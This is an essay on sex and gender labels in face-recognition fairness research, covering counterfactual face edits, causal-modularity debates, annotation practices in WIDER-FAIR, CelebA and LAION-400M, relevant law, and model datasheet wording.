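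Counterfactual pairing made the classifier less sensitive to the edited cues but more sensitive to hair length, as the explanation predicts. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which trains a new classifier to imitate a standard one, using the average of the standard classifier's internal representations of the original and edited pictures. The standard classifier depends less on hair length than the paired one, so the new classifier does too.

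The theorem also assumes that sex and the correct answer are unrelated. That is doubtful for blond hair, since celebrity women probably dye their hair blond more often than celebrity men. The hair-length edits are therefore better evidence for the explanation than the theorem. A classifier can pass a test that edits anatomy and still treat women and men very differently.

### Whether sex can change while its social meaning stays the same

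Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that counterfactual tests of this kind misunderstand what sex is. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the more competitive ones. A standard causal diagram shows two paths from sex to admission, one direct and one through choice of department. To find the direct effect, the analyst keeps the department the same and switches the applicant's sex.

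This requires modularity, the assumption that one part of the diagram can be changed without changing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that there is no "sex-on-its-own" to switch. In their view, the idea that mathematics is for men is part of what being a man or a woman means in this society, so it can't be a separate effect of sex. By analogy, one Catholic can skip Mass and still be a Catholic, but if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now, and nobody could assume that being Catholic would have the same effects.

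The objection applies to edited faces, although their paper isn't about them. If long hair and lipstick are part of what it means socially to be a woman, then giving a long-haired woman a heavy jaw shows how a classifier responds to a heavy jaw with long hair, not how it would treat her as a man. The theorem about hair length has the same weakness because it assumes that sex doesn't cause hair length. That is reasonable if "sex" means physical traits such as jaws and beards, but not if it means a social position with rules about hair.

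Some defenders of causal tests reply that the relevant cause is perceived sex or race, not the category itself. This suits photographs well, since a classifier receives only the picture. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the fair point that one must still say what the category is before asking about its effects. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes backtracking counterfactuals, which don't assume modularity.

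Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) probably give the best reply, in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They accept that such categories are socially constructed but deny that this rules out causal claims. They give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecked because the object was crimson and, at a different level of detail, that it pecked because the object was red. Changing the object from red to blue necessarily changes its shade too, but redness can still cause the pecking.

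On this account, race or sex relates to the features that make it up as "red" relates to its shades. The researcher must list the features that count, and Mossé and colleagues call this list an alignment. Changing a person's sex then means changing features on the list. The alignment can be challenged on both factual and moral grounds, and a different alignment can lead to a different verdict on whether discrimination occurred. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) lists Hu and Kohler-Hausmann among those who still hold that comparisons with everything else equal can't measure an effect of race.

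The reply seems right for face audits, but most studies don't provide everything it requires. Jung and colleagues come close, because they publish their list. They chose to leave hair length off it, and someone who thinks hair is part of the category would add it and edit the pictures again. The framework also requires that different ways of making the same high-level change have roughly the same effect, as different shades of red do for the bird. Counterfactual pairing made a classifier respond less to jaws and beards and more to hair. A single "effect of sex" would hide that difference, so it would be better to report the effect of each group of features separately.

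Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection does not undermine the hairstyle-balancing experiments as explanations of the accuracy gap, because the experiments measure how visible hair affects similarity scores, which doesn't require changing anyone's sex. The objection does count against using the experiments to excuse the gap. Women arrive at a passport gate with their own hair, and the mistakes it causes are part of the gate's error rate for women. An auditor checking whether the gate works as well for women as for men should therefore leave hairstyles as they are. Balancing them is the right method for an engineer trying to find out why the gate fails.

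## How dataset authors choose between "sex" and "gender"

The researchers who study hair and beards write about a "gender gap" in face recognition, while Jung and colleagues divide the faces in CelebA by "sex". Authors seldom explain such choices, and those who do usually point to earlier papers, a technical standard, ethics or the law, with less attention to how the labels were produced.

### Custom and standards

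Authors can follow custom even when they think another word is more accurate. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan and colleagues quote the ISO/IEC definitions of both words. They conclude that "the term sex would be more appropriate" for their study but write "gender" "in consistency with the existing studies". "Sex" would also have been doubtful under those definitions, because the labels in UTKFace and FairFace record perceived categories.

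Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018), who studied pictures of eyes in *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems*, also acknowledge the difference between sex and gender but use "gender" to "be consistent with the previous work in this area".

Their results partly justify the word "gender", though not for the reason they give. A neural network matched the label for 80.8% of pictures of the whole eye region but only 63.4% of pictures of the iris alone, compared with about 50% for guessing. About 60% of the women's pictures and none of the men's showed eye make-up, and accuracy fell when the researchers trained the network without the women who wore it. This suggests that the network relied partly on make-up, which reflects gender expression more than sex.

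Keeping the usual word lets anyone who searches for "gender classification" find the earlier results, but it also lets old assumptions spread unchecked. In *Sex and Gender in the Computer Graphics Research Literature*, Dodik, Sellán and colleagues (2022) surveyed the technical papers presented since 2015 at SIGGRAPH, a leading computer graphics conference, and found 64 that mentioned sex or gender. Every paper that used either one as a variable gave it two values and used it as a proxy for something else, such as body proportions or speech. None of the 64 acknowledged people who fit neither value. Dodik and colleagues argue that when a conference publishes only such papers, authors and reviewers have a reason to conform.

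In *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues depart from custom by writing "sex" throughout their survey of bias research, "in accordance with ISO/IEC 22116". They reason that the studies they survey mostly consider appearance, not cultural or religious norms. But appearance includes hair and make-up as well as biological traits. They list make-up separately, as part of a person's behaviour, so their scheme doesn't count it as part of sex. The labels in most face datasets don't make that separation.

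The standard was also still a draft in 2020, and that draft defined both sex and gender as "the state of being male or female", distinguishing them only by the factors involved. The version published in 2021 defined gender as a "classification as male, female or another category". An annotator's judgement of a face is a classification that relies heavily on social cues, so the final text supports "gender" for such labels at least as well as "sex", although its notes on self-declaration and self-presentation fit an annotator's guess poorly.

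### Ethics

Jung and colleagues chose the term "sex" for the labels in CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild on ethical grounds. They write that both datasets use "gender", although the field in CelebA is called "Male". In their view, "gender" raises concerns because it "can suggest meanings linked to social identities", while "sex" refers more accurately to biological characteristics.

Their new term, "sex", fits part of their study well, because the nine cues they chose for judging the edited faces are all at least partly biological. With guidance from fairness experts, they picked these cues from a list of 20 masculine and feminine features that the AI model GPT-4o helped compile. But they also compared women with men using CelebA's original labels, which record somebody's overall impression of a face. Their paper therefore uses "sex" both for anatomy they edited and for somebody's guess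 about an unedited face. Their ethics statement also counts make-up among the features that represent biological sex.

Labeling faces by "sex" instead of "gender" still raises an ethical problem. A trans man whose photograph is labeled "gender: female" has reason to object that nobody asked him. If a researcher renames the field "sex", they have no more evidence for the label than before. The label may match the man's birth certificate, but it now appears to disclose a private fact about him.

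### Law, and the faces WIDER-FAIR leaves out

*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) adds ethnicity and sex labels to pictures from WIDER FACE, a standard test set for face detection with 32,203 images and 393,703 faces. The team chose these attributes because fairness researchers often use them and because they are "generally protected by anti-discrimination laws". An earlier group had added skin tone labels to WIDER FACE, but this team labelled ethnicity instead because EU law refers to racial or ethnic origin.

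The law is a good reason to measure a group's error rate, but it doesn't make a label accurate. Moussi and colleagues recognize this and stress that "sex" in their dataset always means perceived sex, which one person judged from the images.

The team first removed every image containing a face that was extremely blurred, almost completely hidden or smaller than 0.15% of the picture. One annotator then labelled the ethnicity and sex of each remaining face. The annotator could choose "Undetermined" for an unclear face, or "Other" for an ethnicity outside the four listed. The team removed any image in which at least one face got either answer.

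Moussi and colleagues report that 16,256 images remain. The counts for the eight combinations of sex and ethnicity add up to the same total, although WIDER FACE averages about 12 faces per image. So either every remaining image shows only one face, or the figure counts faces rather than images. About 71% of the faces are White, and the smallest of the eight groups has only 609 faces.

To check the labels, the team used a face recognition network to convert the clearest faces into vectors, then had a simple classifier predict each face's label from those of similar faces. Most predictions matched the annotator's labels, which is evidence that the annotator was consistent, but not that the labels were correct. If the annotator had labeled every woman with a certain kind of face male, the classifier would have labeled them male too.

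Moussi and colleagues dropped uncertain faces to avoid forcing a guess, which is a sensible aim. Removing the whole image does more harm than removing only the uncertain face. Suppose an annotator is unsure about 5% of faces, the share that RAF-DB's creators reported, and that uncertainty about one face is independent of uncertainty about the others. A portrait of one person then has a 95% chance of staying in the dataset, but a picture of ten people has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰), and one of 30 people has a 21% chance. The audit loses most of its pictures of crowds, which test detectors on small and partly hidden faces.

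Dropping faces that an annotator can't confidently classify can also hide a gap in detection rates between women and men. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the faces the annotator can classify and 60% of those the annotator is unsure about, regardless of sex. If the annotator is unsure about 100 of 1,000 women and 40 of 1,000 men, the detector finds 87.0% of the women and 88.8% of the men. Without the uncertain faces, it finds 90% of both, and the gap of 1.8 percentage points disappears.

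Moussi and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector and found that it located 76.0% of female faces and 73.0% of male ones. Earlier studies conflict on whether detectors work better on female or male faces, so a selection rule that moves the gap by a point or two could affect the answer. The exact rates also call for some caution, because detectors in the experiments on ethnicity located at least 83% of the faces in every group. That is hard to reconcile with rates below 80% for both women and men unless the test faces or the training differed.

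An audit of face detection uses the label only to sort faces into groups, so Moussi and colleagues could have kept the uncertain faces and reported their detection rate in a third row. That row would also be the best evidence available on whether detectors miss people whom viewers find hard to classify. Auditors of a gender classifier have less choice, because they need a label to check the classifier's output against.

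### What "sex" and "gender" imply

Calling an annotator's guess "sex" can make it look like a biological fact. In *Auto-essentialization*, Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) argue that automation makes this more likely. Annotators assign categories to pictures, often with little explanation, and a program learns which visual patterns go with each category. When the program labels a new face, it appears to detect something intrinsic to the person, and the annotators' judgement is no longer visible.

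Scheuerman and colleagues trace this idea back to early gender classifiers. In 1991, a team built a network called SexNet on the premise that people can read sex from a face. It misclassified 8.1% of faces, while human viewers misclassified 11.6%. A year later, another team measured 16 geometric features, such as eyebrow thickness and nose width, and classified 87.5% of new pictures correctly. Scheuerman and colleagues take the errors as evidence that faces don't divide neatly into two kinds. That is a fair conclusion about faces, but it doesn't extend to sex, because people's chromosomes could fall into two groups even if their facial features didn't.

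Much of their article connects face classification with the colonial era, when European scientists measured skulls and bodies to rank races and claimed that clear differences between men and women were a sign of superiority. This history shows how easily people can trust face measurements more than they should, though it doesn't show that any particular label is wrong.

Giggle, the women-only app in the Australian court case, is a more recent example. Scheuerman and colleagues report that in 2021 its website called the selfie check "Bio-Science, not pseudo-science" and named Kairos as the supplier. Kairos's software misclassified some Black women in a later test, and the scientific language makes it harder for a woman excluded by such an error to dispute it.

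This criticism applies to "gender" as well as "sex", because a program can make either look like a fixed property of the face. Scheuerman and colleagues write "gender/sex". They also doubt that better accuracy for Black women would solve the problem, since a more accurate program would still be based on the idea that facial structure reveals an essential gender or sex. Even so, a shopper whom a machine keeps calling "sir" would probably prefer the more accurate program.

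"Gender" has a different problem, because many readers will take it to mean identity. Quaresmini and Zanotti define gender mainly by how people see themselves, which nobody can read from a photograph. They argue that gender classifiers are meant to separate women from men but rely on features that at best correlate with being female or male. On this view, "sex" would be the less misleading name for the classifiers' output.

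That conclusion is doubtful for real classifiers, because those in the 2019 Instagram test matched trans people's stated gender far more often than their sex assigned at birth. The outputs probably correspond more closely to how a person looks to others than to sex or identity.

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct a classifier's output, much as someone can correct a stranger who calls them "sir". This could work at a kiosk with a screen, and the corrected label would be a self-report. It can't help with pictures from the web, because the people in them don't know that anyone has labelled them. Quaresmini and Zanotti point out that it also wouldn't help people who reject every category on offer.

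Dataset authors can justify calling an annotator's label "gender" if they define gender as the social category other people assign to a person, as some sociologists do. But the definition has to appear wherever the results do, because a reader who sees only a table headed "gender" won't know which meaning is intended.

Sometimes it is best to use neither word. Dodik and colleagues recommend measuring the trait that a study needs. Designers of a virtual fitting room can measure hip width, and if an audit is about hair covering the face, annotators can mark how much of the face is visible. These labels are easier to check and don't require anyone to guess a person's sex or gender. They can't replace an audit of how a system treats women, however, because a system can discriminate against women even when no single trait explains the discrimination.

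### What "perceived" leaves open

Adding "perceived" improves a label by making clear that someone judged the person from appearance. Researchers still disagree about whether the next word should be "sex" or "gender". *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* uses "perceived sex", while *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* uses "perceived gender".

| Dataset | Wording | Who or what made the judgement | Treatment of doubtful cases |
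|---|---|---|---|
| WIDER-FAIR | Perceived sex | One person | Removed, with the whole image |
| CelebA, in the 2026 audit | Perceived sex | A professional labelling company | Little documentation |
| LAION-400M annotations | Perceived gender | A classifier trained on other AI models' answers | Separate values for "unclear" and "mixed" |

The CelebA audit uses "sex" for the groups it compares and "gendered" for the social standards it studies, such as the expectation that attractive women look young.

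But even "perceived sex" may suggest that annotators looked mainly at anatomy. In CelebA, the "Male" label has a correlation of −0.789 with "Wearing Lipstick" and −0.667 with "Heavy Makeup". A correlation of −1 with lipstick would mean that everyone without the "Male" label wore it and nobody with the label did. These figures show that CelebA's labels can't separate sex from styling. They don't prove that annotators used lipstick as a cue, because most of the celebrities who wore it were probably women anyway.

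The LAION-400M annotations cover far more people, 199,931,986 in about 107.5 million web images. Girrbach and colleagues found them with a detection program and left out anyone who appeared too small to judge. Three AI models labelled a sample of three million as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team selected 100,000 of these, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used 80% of them to train a classifier that labelled everyone else.

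For nearly all of these people, no human looked at the image, so "perceived gender" here means a classifier's prediction of what a viewer would perceive. When two people checked 648 images, the classifier never confused male and female. But when the person was mostly hidden and the human viewers answered "unclear", it sometimes chose male or female from clothing. The classifier was 97.2% accurate on the team's own test images, but this probably overstates its accuracy because those images came from the same selection of mostly agreed cases. It was 95% accurate on one independent dataset and 90% on another, FACET, whose labels Girrbach and colleagues suspect contain errors.

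They give two reasons for using a binary label, though they concede that omitting a nonbinary option contributes to "the broader erasure of non-binary individuals". The first reason is that visible cues often match the sex a person was assigned at birth but aren't enough to identify someone as nonbinary. The second is that current methods rarely produce a nonbinary label. One AI model hardly ever used it, and annotators gave it to fewer than 1% of the people in FACET.

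The first reason is mostly right. The second is weaker because a rare category can still matter, and 1% of the people in this dataset would be about two million. But using "nonbinary" more often wouldn't solve the problem already noted with FACET's label. "Unclear" is the better option for a viewer, and Girrbach and colleagues already include it. They also warn against using the labels to make claims about individuals, which the word "perceived" alone would not prevent.

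Readers also can't tell from the word whose perception the label records. In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collect and label pictures. The researchers found that workers' social positions and experiences influenced how they applied identity categories, although clients often expect quick, objective answers. Social biases could enter the data when clients' instructions ignored this influence.

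Annotators usually don't choose the categories they assign. *Products of Positionality* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2024) examines how tech workers shape identity concepts in computer vision. An engineer who provides only "male" and "female" buttons, for example, prevents annotators from answering "unsure". A dataset's documentation should therefore describe the instructions and options as well as the annotators.

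A dataset's documentation should also mention what the annotators might already have known about the people pictured. WIDER-FAIR's sample pictures include Barack Obama, for example. An annotator who recognizes him doesn't need to judge his sex from his face, so the label may partly record general knowledge, which annotators don't have for unknown people in the same dataset.

### Laws and reporting rules

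Dataset authors who want their audits to be useful in court have a reason to write "sex", because many discrimination laws use that word. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, lists sex but not gender among the prohibited grounds of discrimination. The legal meaning of "sex" can still be wider than biology. In *P v S and Cornwall County Council* (1996), the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules on equal treatment of men and women protected a worker dismissed for undergoing gender reassignment.

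Moussi and colleagues also cite the EU's AI Act, which they say requires systems to detect, prevent and mitigate bias. The duty in Article 10 is narrower. Providers of high-risk AI systems must examine their data for biases that could affect people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The Act doesn't define "sex" or "gender", so providers can't use it to decide which of the two labels to use.

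In April 2025, the UK Supreme Court held in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "sex" in Britain's Equality Act 2010 means biological sex. A gender recognition certificate changes a person's legal sex for many other purposes, but not under this Act. The Act separately protects people from discrimination because of gender reassignment.

After that ruling, a British auditor who labels a column of annotators' guesses "sex" may appear to have measured the legal category. The guesses can still be relevant to a discrimination claim, since the court noted that a trans woman can claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman. For that claim, data labelled "perceived sex" would be more fitting evidence than a birth record.

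The Australian judges in Tickle v Giggle used a definition of gender identity that includes appearance, and US passport rules on sex markers have changed repeatedly. An author who gives a legal reason for choosing "sex" or "gender" should therefore name the law, because "protected attribute" alone could refer to several things.

Research guidelines mainly call for clear definitions. The SAGER guidelines, published in 2016, advise authors in all fields to use "sex" and "gender" carefully and to explain how they took each into account. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, give an example of how this can be done in AI research. They asked ten language models to imagine the writer of a sentence, such as one about a favourite doll, and defined "gender" as the category a model attributes to that writer. They state that they didn't measure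 sex, and they avoid "female" and "male" because those words more often refer to sex.

A face dataset could define gender almost as Bolzoni and Capraro do, with an annotator in place of the model. But a good definition doesn't guarantee a good measurement. They code a boy as 0, a girl as 1 and a nonbinary writer as 0.5, which places nonbinary people halfway between boys and girls, though nothing in their definition implies that.

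Conferences could require face dataset papers to define what a sex or gender field records. The 2025 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included a question about whether authors had documented any new dataset, but none specifically about what a sex or gender field records. Reviewers can still ask, and the answer usually needs only two or three sentences.

### Wording for three kinds of dataset

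These sentences belong in the datasheet, the document that explains how a dataset was made. The right wording depends on the available evidence and the purpose of the audit.

**A face recognition audit with passport data.** Suppose an airport wants to know whether its passport gates reject women more often than men. The passport supplies recorded sex, and the column should be called `recorded_sex`. The datasheet could read:

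> "Recorded sex" is the marker (M, F or X) that the audit team copied from each traveller's passport, along with the issuing country and date of issue. The team did not ask travellers about their sex or gender or compare the marker with their photographs.

Travellers whose passports are marked X need their own row. Even if there are too few of them for a firm conclusion, reporting them is better than removing them without saying so. Under the 2024 ISO/IEC standard, the airport could not report results by "sex" using the passport marker alone.

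**A face detection set from the web.** The creators can't ask the people pictured, so the label should record a perceived category. They could write:

> Three annotators independently viewed the whole picture and labeled the person's perceived category as "looks like a woman or girl", "looks like a man or boy" or "unsure". The dataset includes all three votes and the instructions. The creators kept faces marked "unsure" and report their detection rate separately. Nobody asked the people pictured about their sex or gender.

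"Perceived sex" or "perceived gender" would also be an acceptable heading for this description. If a program supplied the labels, the datasheet should give the program's name, its version, and the source of its training labels.

**A consented set where the creators can ask.** Here the default should be the participant's own answer about gender, with a question on sex assigned at birth only if the study needs it. The datasheet could read:

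> The gender identity column contains participants' answers to the question "What is your current gender?" on the day of the photograph. They could choose "woman", "man", "nonbinary", "another term" with space to write it, or "prefer not to answer". An optional question asked what sex was on their original birth certificate, and the creators store those answers in another column.

Dataset creators who want to audit gender classifiers can add viewers' votes in a third column and score the same output against both identity and appearance. Publishing the birth-certificate column requires more care, because in a set of 2,000 people, anyone who can download it alongside the identity column can pick out the transgender participants and look at their faces. Creators can avoid this by restricting access to the birth-certificate column, running the comparisons themselves and publishing only error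 rates for groups large enough that no one can identify a participant.
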